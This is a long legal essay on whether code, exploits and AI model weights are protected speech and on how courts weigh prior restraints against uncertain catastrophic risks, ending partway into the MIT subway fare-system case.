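Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Martin, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

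Martin thought that what code does should matter later, when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. He pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which applies to rules that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Under that test, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. This is much easier than proving that damage will surely and immediately follow. Martin also wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in exchanging code. He did not apply the test himself because the government had just amended its rules. Instead, he sent the case back for the trial court to decide first whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole.

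In the next case, film studios sought an injunction against Eric Corley, whose magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the CSS encryption from DVDs. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection, and a judge ordered Corley to stop posting the program or linking to it. The appeals court upheld both parts of the order (Seltzer 2006, *Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems*).

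In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to inform another. The court still upheld the injunction because the order targeted the program's "capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt CSS", which the court did not regard as speech.

*Corley* is therefore the most useful of these rulings for a government that wants to stop the release of a program. An official can object to what the program does and claim not to care what people learn from it. If a judge agrees that the order is unrelated to content, the government can cite *Madsen*, the abortion clinic case, to argue that the heavy presumption against prior restraints does not apply. But an order against posting code also stops people from reading it. Corley's readers could no longer study DeCSS on his site, whatever the studios' reason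 for suing.

In 2004, a California appeals court gave the same program more protection in a trade secret suit. It reversed a preliminary injunction because there was too little evidence that the DVD encryption method was still secret when the judge granted the order.

### The Third Circuit's 2026 test

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected "code is speech", the phrase lawyers had used for about twenty-five years to sum up these cases. The plaintiff, Defense Distributed, is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It sued after New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers.

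Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code but does not do so automatically. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside it. A court must look at the facts of each case, and in particular at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
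- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause thought Martin's comparison with music failed because a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who said that robbing a bank can teach others how to do it but is still not speech. The example is weaker than it looks because the robber commits the crime while giving the lesson, whereas posting a file only makes a later act easier, as publishing a printed manual does.

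The Third Circuit panel did not decide whether the gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed its file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but had not explained what particular files did or conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The panel therefore upheld the dismissal without reaching the prior restraint claim.

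Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code. That is true in that the Third Circuit had not previously recognised any such protection. But the test also changes who must prove what. Under Krause's approach, the author has to show that the code is expressive before the presumption applies and the government has to justify the restraint. An author facing a temporary restraining order might have only an afternoon to gather that evidence, whereas Bernstein had years to collect statements from cryptographers.

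The test may not last. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the U.S. Supreme Court to adopt Martin's rule, under which function matters only after a court accepts that code is speech. It also objects that developers of unfamiliar technology would have to supply expert-level explanations before evidence-gathering begins. According to the petition, a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five considerations within two weeks and refused emergency relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts. The latest entry on the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) is New Jersey's opposition, filed on November 25. The justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

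### Working exploits

None of these rulings concerned an exploit that a researcher published to demonstrate a security flaw. DeCSS comes closest because it defeated a technical protection and anyone could run it. Krause also said that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment.

Her test is fairly clear at the extremes. A researcher who shows colleagues twenty lines of annotated source code to prove that a flaw exists has a good claim to coverage, while a gang that sells a compiled program for locking up a hospital's files has almost none. Many published exploits fall between these cases because other researchers can learn from the source code, but it also works against real systems as soon as somebody runs it.

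A judge might ban the program but allow the explanation. The value of this narrower order depends on how hard it is to write the program from the explanation. If a competent attacker with an AI system could do so in an hour, the order would prevent very little. If it took months, the order would give defenders time to repair the flaw, but it would also deprive them of a quick way to check their own systems for it.

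### Model weights

No reported decision appears to settle whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher argue that they are probably not. They liken the algorithms for training and running a model to Snuffle, the encryption program in *Bernstein*, because engineers write, discuss and revise those algorithms. They compare weights to object code, which they believe the Ninth Circuit left unprotected in that case, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine.

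That misreads the case. Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on object code because Snuffle did not involve any, and *Corley* presumed that object code could be speech between programmers. Comparing weights to object code may also make weights look more like speech than they are. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that object code mostly derives from something a human wrote, whereas humans do not program weights in the same way. The paper is about copyright and leaves the First Amendment question open, but the difference would help a government lawyer in either field.

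Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree with Mark and Scher that distributing weights is conduct. They base this on how people use weights, arguing that weights are mainly functional and that people do not communicate with one another through them.

Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, in a brief filed for the Cato Institute and several civil liberties and industry groups after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They argue that Anthropic's choices in designing Claude are protected expression, because the company selects the training data and gives the model editorial directions, much as human editors shape a newspaper. Mark and Scher also set out a version of this argument, in which a language model's function is itself expressive and no court could separate function from expression the way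 it might separate a skyscraper's lift shafts from its appearance.

The brief was about retaliation, and its argument is strong against officials who punish a company for the opinions built into its model. The argument is less persuasive about the release of weights. Weights do convey the company's choices to users, as a printed book conveys an author's. But an official who fears that a model can help somebody culture a pathogen is objecting to the model's abilities rather than its opinions, and under *Corley* a court could direct an order at that ability.

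Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which Defense Distributed quotes in its petition, supports arguments on both sides. She wrote that an algorithm may "simply implement" a person's expressive choice, but she questioned whether a person has made such a choice when a platform leaves the decision to a large language model.

The scientific use of model weights is a better argument for covering them than editorial choice is. Fletcher valued source code partly because colleagues could compile it and test the author's claims, and outside researchers often need the weights to test a claim about what happens inside a model. But a biologist who mails a virus sample to a colleague also makes her work easier to check, and few people would call the sample speech. Under Krause's test, a release to researchers who study how the model works would have a fair chance of coverage,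 much better than a release to customers who only want to run it.

If weights are not speech, an order against releasing them is not a prior restraint, and the government need not meet the harm test, though it would still need a legal right to sue. If weights are speech, Mark and Scher believe Congress could still require approval before release, with procedural safeguards like those required by *Freedman*. Either way, the paper describing how to train the model has a much stronger claim to protection than the weights do, and a rival with enough computing power could use the paper to produce its own weights.

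### Access to a running model

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos did not lead to a ruling on whether access to a model is speech. EFF, the digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. It also cites an open letter in which security experts warned that the order kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws.

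Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model, because the user means to express something and readers have their own right to receive it. They doubt that a court would treat the model itself as a speaker. Protection for the text does not necessarily extend to the service that produces it, just as the right to publish a photograph does not include a right to a particular camera. But a government that cut off a tool millions of people relied on for reading and writing would, in practice, restrict a great deal of speech.

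In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit found no protected speech in software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Customers were supposed to follow its signals automatically, and the court reasoned that the program worked "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". A chatbot's explanation of a cipher has no effect until someone reads it and decides what to do, but an AI agent that breaks into a network on command gives the user nothing to consider, so access to it looks much more like the use of a machine.

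### Instructions that help criminals

Even if a finding is speech, the government can argue that technical instructions deserve less protection because they add little to public debate. Warren took roughly this view of the hydrogen bomb article. Robert Bork, then a Yale law professor, had gone much further in 1971. Mark and Scher report that he proposed protecting only political speech and excluding "scientific, educational, commercial or literary expressions". The Supreme Court has not accepted that limit. Martin quoted its 1957 statement that ideas about science, like those about morality and art, have the full protection of the First Amendment.

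Instructions for a crime are harder to defend than scientific ideas in general. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh (2004) asks whether the First Amendment needs a new exception for information that helps people commit crimes, and notes that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed the question. His broad definition covers speech that makes "crimes, torts, or other harms" easier (quoted in Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading*), which could include a chemistry textbook or a news report about a faulty lock.

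Volokh would protect speech that can help people commit crimes, with three exceptions: speech to a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use the information for crime, speech of the few kinds that have almost no lawful value, and speech that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even though it also has lawful uses.

Courts have come closest to adopting his exception for a known criminal audience. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb knowing that they intend to use the lesson for a violent federal crime. The Fourth Circuit upheld the ban 2–1 in 2025. The majority reasoned that such teaching is "integral" to the crime that follows and therefore unprotected (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). That reasoning does not cover a paper posted publicly, because its author rarely knows what a particular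 reader intends.

The exception for speech with almost no lawful value would rarely cover an attack finding. Defenders need to know which component fails, under what conditions, and how to tell whether a repair has worked, and a vague warning would not include these details. Fletcher made a similar point about cryptography, writing that "the devil" is often in the algorithmic details. The AAUP, the American professors' association, argued in Junger's case that cryptographic code is protected expression. Threats of liability can also silence researchers who have no criminal purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who defeated software protecting digital music and then faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings.

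Technical detail also matters to voters. A citizen who hears that a voting machine is insecure can do little with the claim until independent experts have checked it, and those experts need the method to check it. Bernstein's code and Morland's article were both technical demonstrations that a government policy made no sense. Most readers could not have followed either one, but they could have learned from people who did.

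This reply is weakest against the exception for extraordinary harm, because Volokh would apply that exception even to valuable speech. A recipe for a plague might help vaccine researchers and still be too dangerous to publish. But the exception has no clear minimum probability, and almost any result in virology or code-breaking could contribute to a disaster if enough other things went wrong. The law on prior restraint would also still apply to speech that fell within the exception. Obscenity is already unprotected, yet *Freedman* still requires a censor to prove promptly in court that the material is obscene.

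## How courts weigh an uncertain catastrophe

An exception for extraordinary harm needs a rule about how likely the harm must be, and American courts have two that conflict. Justice Brennan wrote in the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers decision that the First Amendment tolerates no restraint on the press based on "surmise or conjecture". Learned Hand's formula, which Chief Justice Burger borrowed for *Nebraska Press*, discounts the gravity of a harm by its improbability, so a grave enough harm can justify a restraint even if it is very unlikely. Hand's formula might therefore allow a court to block a paper that has a one in ten thousand chance of helping somebody start a pandemic, although Brennan's rule would protect it.

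### *Dennis* and the discounting formula

The formula became national law in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders under the Smith Act. The act made it a crime to conspire to teach or advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors did not charge the leaders with violence or an attempted uprising. After a nine-month trial, all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

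Earlier cases had required a "clear and present danger", and no revolution was near in 1948. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, answered that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". He adopted Hand's formula and said that likelihood of success was not the criterion, because even a doomed uprising would damage the country. He conceded that the resulting test was "not a neat, mathematical formulary".

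The formula required Vinson to discount the evil by its improbability, but he did not estimate the chance of an uprising, or even say whether it was high or low. He pointed instead to the party's discipline, the "inflammable nature of world conditions" and revolts in other countries.

Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but thought no judge could apply such a test, because it would require predicting how well Communist propaganda would work and how fast the government might decay, questions that "baffle the best informed foreign offices". He expected judges' answers to reflect their own politics. Jackson proposed dropping the danger requirement for organised conspiracies. In a suit to stop publication, the heavy presumption against prior restraint means that the same doubt should favour the author.

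Jackson also thought courts could handle a street-corner speech, because any danger from it "has matured by the time of trial or it was never present". A judge who rules before publication has to decide without knowing whether the danger will materialize.

A government lawyer who relies on *Dennis* has other difficulties. The jury in that case found that the defendants intended to overthrow the government, whereas someone who publishes a technical paper usually intends no harm. *Brandenburg* has since replaced the test for advocacy with a stricter one. According to the University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*, even Hand privately still preferred the far more protective approach he had taken in an earlier case, *Masses*, and wrote as he did in 1950 because he felt bound by precedent. But a lawyer can still cite the formula because of *Nebraska Press*.

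### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows what a judge must do to apply the formula. A researcher has found a flaw in the software that controls chemical plants. If she keeps it to herself, there is a 0.10% chance that within five years somebody will cause a gas release that kills one million people. Publishing would give attackers a usable method and raise the chance to 0.11%.

The increase is 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Multiplying this by a million deaths gives an expected loss of 100 lives, which is an average. Publication will almost certainly make no difference, but there is a very small chance that it will lead to a million deaths.

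The existing risk has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, ten times what publication would add. An injunction would not reduce that existing risk, because the plants are vulnerable whether or not the paper appears. Only the marginal risk counts against publication, meaning how much publication changes the chance of harm, given what others already know or will soon find. An official who testifies about how badly the plants are protected is mostly describing the existing risk.

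Suppose that publication also frightens the plants' owners into repairing the software, and that the repairs lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, saving 200 lives on average. The chance after publication is then 0.09%, so an injunction that seemed to save 100 lives would instead result in 100 more deaths on average.

Small changes to the assumptions keep reversing the answer:

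| Assumption | Expected deaths from added attacks | Expected lives saved by added repairs | Net effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody repairs anything | 100 | 0 | 100 lives lost |
| Publication prompts repairs | 100 | 200 | 100 lives saved |
| Publication prompts repairs, but nine-tenths of the added danger exists anyway because attackers already have the method | 10 | 200 | 190 lives saved |
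| A private warning to the owners would have brought three-quarters of the repairs | 100 | 50 | 50 lives lost |

The last row matters most to an author, because a private warning can provide much of the benefit of publication without helping anyone do harm. But this depends on owners acting on the warning, and some do nothing until the public finds out.

If a second team will publish the same flaw in six months, an order against the first author can prevent only the danger of those six months, which is about 10 of the 100 deaths if the risk is spread evenly over the five years. The order also delays the repairs by six months, causing about 20 deaths. Justice Douglas relied on similar reasoning in 1971, noting that numerous sets of the Pentagon Papers were already outside anyone's control and that the President had sent one to Congress.

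No court could check these estimates. To tell a 0.10% risk from a 0.11% risk with the reliability that medical researchers usually want, a clinical trial would need about 1.6 million patients in each group. A judge can observe only one country, with one set of chemical plants, and the feared event has never happened. The witnesses would offer educated guesses, and an error of about a hundredth of a percentage point could reverse the ruling.

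Even with perfect figures, the judge would have to decide how many expected deaths justify silencing an author. Under Hand's formula, the judge asks whether the danger "justifies such invasion of free speech as is necessary", but the formula has no common unit for comparing lives with speech.

Justice Stewart's harm test doesn't require this arithmetic. A disaster with a 99.89% chance of not happening is not sure to happen, so a court would not issue an injunction. It would also refuse one if publication raised the chance of the disaster by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. This is the best reason for wanting something like Hand's formula, and anyone who defends the word "surely" has to accept that result or explain it away.

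### The argument for precaution

The argument that some errors cannot be undone is the reasoning behind Judge Warren's "disparity of risk". It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall a published finding, but a court can lift an order.
2. The feared event would kill so many people that nothing could make up for it.
3. Publication makes the event more likely, by an amount that nobody can show to be negligible.
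4. A judge who does not know which mistake she is making should risk the one that somebody can correct later.
5. She should therefore forbid publication until the doubt is resolved.

A court can lift an order, but that does not undo an explosion that an earlier repair would have prevented.

The heavy presumption against prior restraint requires the government to show that the harm is real. If even a small added risk of catastrophe can justify restraint, that burden shifts to the author, who must show that the added risk is negligible. Since neither side can measure the risk, whoever has the burden will usually lose.

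Courts decide these cases mostly by preferring the mistake they can correct later, which is sensible when a delay will reduce the danger or the judge's uncertainty. A company may need three weeks to distribute a repair, for example, or an independent laboratory may need ten days to test whether a method works. But no trial will reveal whether an unknown reader in an unknown country would have used a weapon design, so an order based on that doubt lasts indefinitely.

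The argument therefore supports a short order with a definite end much better than an open-ended one. Under *Nebraska Press*, though, even a short order needs full justification.

### It would justify almost any restraint

Nearly every result in virology or cryptography has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so an argument that requires only a nonzero chance could suppress most of both fields. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) feared a similar outcome for physics. He wrote that courts would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors if judges stopped every experiment they could not understand. He also cited an 1892 New York case in which a court refused to stop a builder's blasting that had already damaged the property next door, reasoning that calling blasting inherently unlawful would "put an end to all public improvements".

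Defenders of precaution can reasonably answer by setting a minimum probability and ignoring any risk below it. But this turns the argument into another test of probability, because a court would still have to choose the minimum and decide whether the evidence reaches it.

If the loss is infinite, a minimum probability is unavoidable. Johnson shows this with Hand's other famous formula, from a 1947 case about an unattended barge. Under that formula, a careful person takes a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, or B < PL. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, PL is infinite and every precaution is worth taking even at a probability of one in a trillion, but PL is zero and no precaution is worth taking if the probability is zero. Physicists had described the danger from a particle collider as "no risk of any significance whatsoever",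 which could mean either probability.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, tried to avoid the problem in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* by giving extinction a finite price. He applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which some people feared might produce a kind of matter that would convert the whole planet. Johnson sets out his figures. Posner valued a life at $50,000, because people pay little to avoid tiny risks. He multiplied by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting for time. He put the chance of disaster at one in ten million a year for ten years. The collider's expected benefits were $2.1 billion and its costs $1.7 billion:

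$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (one in a million × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

Posner concluded that the experiment might not be worth running. His figures for the benefits were, in his own words, plucked "out of the air", but he deliberately set them too high. He replies to people who distrust such guesses that exact numbers are unnecessary if a project fails even on assumptions that favour it.

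Johnson tested this by changing two of the guesses slightly. With benefits of $3.0 billion and a value of $35,000 per life, the collider comes out $1.1 billion ahead. He also objected that an improbable death is as great a loss as a likely one. At $5 million per life, a figure economists had taken from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, extinction costs $30 quadrillion and the collider looks like a very bad deal. Counting every year of human life until the Sun destroys the Earth raises the cost to $3.87 septillion. Yet American tort law awards nothing for an instant death that leaves no survivors, so a lawyer could perversely argue that the end of the world would cost nothing.

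Posner's second method is less vulnerable to this criticism. He suggested running the calculation backwards to find how probable a disaster would have to be before a given precaution was worth its cost. In the chemical plant example, the judge would ask whether publication raises the risk by more than the 0.02 points that the repairs remove. She needs to know only whether the increase is above or below that threshold. This helps if one side's estimate is a hundred times the other's, but it cannot settle a case in which honest estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

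### It ignores the harms of secrecy

Keeping a finding secret can also cause deaths, as the repairs in the chemical plant example show. The argument for precaution overlooks this because it assumes that an order merely delays publication. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, has made this objection to precaution in general, arguing that since acting and failing to act both carry risks, a rule against taking risks forbids both and gives no guidance.

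A consistent defender of precaution would count both the deaths that publication might cause and those that suppression might cause, but the first are easier to present in court. A senior official can describe a gas cloud over a city, while the people an early repair would save do not know who they are and have no lawyer. The author can argue for them only by explaining how the flaw works and who needs to know about it, which a temporary order may forbid her to discuss in public.

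### It rewards alarming testimony

Under Hand's formula, a witness who predicts a billion deaths instead of a million makes the government's case a thousand times stronger. Cross-examination rarely exposes an exaggerated forecast. If the disaster does not happen, the witness can say that the injunction prevented it or, if the court refused the injunction, that the country was lucky. A witness who sincerely believes the forecast has not committed perjury.

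Officials have reputations to protect, and a judge can ask what they did about the danger before the author sought to publish. That question is useful because a court can check past conduct. An agency that has known of a flaw for three years without warning anyone will find it hard to argue that publication next week is an emergency.

The strongest objection to excluding alarming testimony is that some alarms are justified. Johnson warns that if judges always find a reason not to hear claims about extreme risks, scientists become the only judges of their own experiments. But he was writing about a machine that no constitutional presumption protected. When the dangerous activity is publication, the presumption against prior restraint already settles who should bear the risk of the judge's uncertainty.

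### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Judges have considered claims of remote disaster in other fields, where no free speech rule limited them. The most extreme claims concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around that the European physics laboratory CERN built under the French-Swiss border. In the American suit, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), two private citizens, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, alleged that the collisions might create a small black hole, a runaway lump of "strange" matter or a magnetic monopole, and that any of these could destroy the Earth.

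They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. The government submitted CERN's safety review, which found "no basis for any concerns". Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, filed a friend-of-the-court brief.

Judge Helen Gillmor held that the collider was not a "major Federal action" and that she had no jurisdiction, because the United States had paid $531 million of the roughly $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote on CERN's council. She therefore never decided whether the collider was safe. She accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

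The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal on different grounds, holding that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle him to sue. He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". An American environmental study would also have changed nothing, because CERN controlled the machine and was not a party to the case. The decision is not binding precedent.

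The European suits ended in much the same way. Physics World reported that the Swiss suit failed because treaties give CERN immunity from legal process. According to Johnson, the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. The collider has since run for years without disaster, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. Its safe operation is reassuring, but cannot show whether the chance of disaster was zero or one in a million.

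The collider rulings offer an author only modest support. They show that judges are reluctant to act on fear of a remote harm, even when the alleged harm is the loss of the planet. But the plaintiffs were private citizens suing the wrong defendant over a machine that belonged to someone else. The Justice Department would be a far more credible plaintiff, and an author in Ohio would have no treaty to protect her.

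An older case about a coal mine is more helpful to a government. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), which Johnson recounts, a railway in the Kentucky mountains sued to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a slope above the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would hit a train only by an improbable coincidence. The Sixth Circuit accepted that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

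Taken literally, "at whatever odds" would stop almost all mining and most driving, but the facts of the case were much narrower. A known company was weakening a known slope above a track that trains used every day, and the harm did not depend on a reader deciding to act. The defendant also had no constitutional right to remove coal. A government lawyer could quote the sentence in a case about a dangerous paper, but the court's reasoning does not address the First Amendment.

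### *Winter* and the demand for likely harm

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to get an ordinary injunction against harm that is only possible. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because of the danger to whales and dolphins. The Navy had used this sonar there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The lower courts had required a plaintiff with a strong legal case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) called that standard "too lenient" and required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely without an injunction.

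*Winter* did not involve speech, so its test is the minimum that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must meet. If an environmental group must show that harm is likely before a judge will restrict sonar, it would be odd to let the government silence an author by showing only that harm is possible. In the chemical plant example, the government would fail even this test unless the judge treated the increase in risk as the injury.

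The Court found it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A government lawyer could argue that this leaves room to restrain publication of an unfamiliar kind of finding. But the Court was discussing the environmental statute, which is meant to make agencies gather information before they act. A court would have to extend that reasoning considerably to forbid a publication because its effects are unknown.

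In another case under the same statute, the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's environmental assessment of a laboratory for dangerous germs at Livermore, according to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). Opponents feared that a terrorist might attack the building or steal a pathogen. The judges found that the department had taken the required "hard look" at those possibilities. They reviewed how carefully officials had considered the risk but let the officials decide how much risk was acceptable. That deference suits an agency approving its own building, but in a suit against an author it would come close to Justice Harlan's 1971 view that judges should not second-guess the executive's prediction.

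### *Clapper* and "certainly impending" injury

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury or face one soon, a requirement called standing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), people who communicated with foreigners challenged a 2008 surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their messages. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money on precautions against a harm they feared, as some had done. According to the UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court*, the vote was five to four, and the majority never considered whether the law was valid.

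The majority objected that the prediction of injury rested on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. If each of five independent steps is 80% likely, there is only about a 33% chance that all five will happen. A forecast that someone will read a paper, understand it, obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out an attack has the same structure.

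*Clapper* would stop many private citizens who fear a disaster from suing to block a paper. It can also hurt an author who wants a ruling before anyone has tried to silence her. It does not directly limit the government, which can usually show an interest in protecting national security. But the government won *Clapper* by arguing that a prediction built on guesses is too speculative for a court, and an author could fairly cite that argument against it.

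The wording is less strict than it looks, because under a footnote in *Clapper*, a "substantial risk" of harm is also enough in some cases. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand argues that courts should read "substantial risk" as expected value, so that a grave harm could count at a lower probability. Courts would then be using Hand's method to decide who may sue. Standing only lets a plaintiff bring a case, so this reading would not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction.

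### When the experts disagree

A judge choosing between experts seldom understands the science as well as the experts do. Trial judges usually follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which they consider whether a theory can be tested, has been peer reviewed, and is generally accepted in its field.

Johnson found these questions almost useless for the collider. Testing the theory meant running the machine the plaintiffs wanted to stop. General acceptance proved little, because the physicists who accepted the safety case belonged to the community whose experiment was being challenged. Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on legal challenges to the collider, also treats the lack of disinterested experts as one of the main obstacles.

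Courts may find the danger easier to weigh in a suit over a hazardous finding, because some of it can be tested. An expert can try a software attack on a copy of the system in a closed laboratory while both sides watch. But laboratory tests can't show whether a foreign government would use a weapon design, or how many plant owners would ignore a private warning.

When judges cannot assess the science themselves, Johnson suggests that they examine how the experts reached their conclusions. They should ask whether the underlying theory is new or unsettled, whether the work contains ordinary mistakes, whether group loyalty has discouraged doubts, and whether the experts gain from a particular answer. He noticed that the collider's safety case had changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes. Two years later theorists showed that the new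 collider might. Physicists then argued that the black holes would evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned that too. By 2008 the case relied on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and the data for five of them came from one paper. Johnson thought a disaster unlikely but concluded that the plaintiffs deserved a serious hearing. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he repeats that courts "can and must evaluate these risks" and again recommends qualitative reasoning.

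He relies partly on a calculation by three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so the true chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an expert puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the expert's argument is wrong, and one in ten thousand that disaster would follow if it is, the risk from a wrong argument alone is one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure. The philosophers noted that journals retract at least 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and that a study of two leading journals found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

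The calculation helped the collider's opponents because it cast doubt on expert assurances of safety. In a suit to stop publication, it weakens the government's case, since the government's experts are the ones asserting danger. If an official is 90% sure that a method would work, but there is a 30% chance that the analysis is unsound, in which case the method would have only a 5% chance of working, the overall probability falls to about 65%. Accounting for possible error therefore makes it harder for the government to meet the "surely" standard.

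Federal rules also let a judge appoint an independent expert. The panel that Warren refused in 1979 could at least have told him which disagreements were about physics and which were about politics. The main obstacle is often time, since a temporary restraining order may leave only days to find a qualified person with no stake in the result. If the expert evidence is still evenly balanced after the hearing, the judge should rule against the government.

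### Evidence that one side cannot see

The government's strongest evidence may be secret. Brennan accepted this but insisted that "mere conclusions" could never be enough, and that an executive seeking an injunction must submit its reasons to a judge's scrutiny. An affidavit stating that publication would gravely harm the country is only a conclusion, so the government must also give a reason, such as an intelligence report that a named group has the equipment and lacks only the method.

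A judge can read such a report alone, as the Ninth Circuit's judges read the classified declarations in Twitter's case. This protects the secret best, but it is also the weakest test of the evidence because nobody who sees the report has an interest in finding mistakes. Lawyers with security clearances, like *The Progressive*'s, can question the report but cannot ask their client about it, and the client is often the person who would notice an error. An independent expert with a clearance could help with both problems. The government can also write a public summary that leaves out its sources, but it would then choose what the author can respond to.

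An author who discovered a dangerous method already knows it, so withholding it from her in court serves no purpose. The real secrets probably concern who could use the method and which systems are exposed. The author has no knowledge of her own on those questions, so a judge should be most careful there with evidence that only the government has seen.

The government cannot always rely on evidence that it refuses to disclose. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit over a military plane crash, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report. The Court explained that in a criminal case the government must either reveal what the defence needs or drop the charges, but that this reasoning does not apply in a civil suit brought by someone else. The government itself brings a suit to stop publication, so an author could argue that it must either show its evidence, at least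 to lawyers with security clearance, or lose.

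## Court orders against security researchers

Companies and public agencies have asked courts to silence security researchers over dangers much smaller than a pandemic. In the main American case, a federal judge in Boston stopped three students from giving a conference talk about flaws in the city's subway tickets. Ten days later another judge ended the order without deciding whether it had been constitutional.

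### The subway talk

In 2008, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a paper on the fare system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA). They wrote it for a course with Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and received an A. The MBTA collects fares with CharlieTickets, which have a magnetic stripe, and CharlieCards, which have a wireless chip. The students planned to present their work on August 10 at DEFCON, a large hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Their announcement, reprinted in the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), began "Want free subway rides for life?" and promised software tools and live demonstrations.

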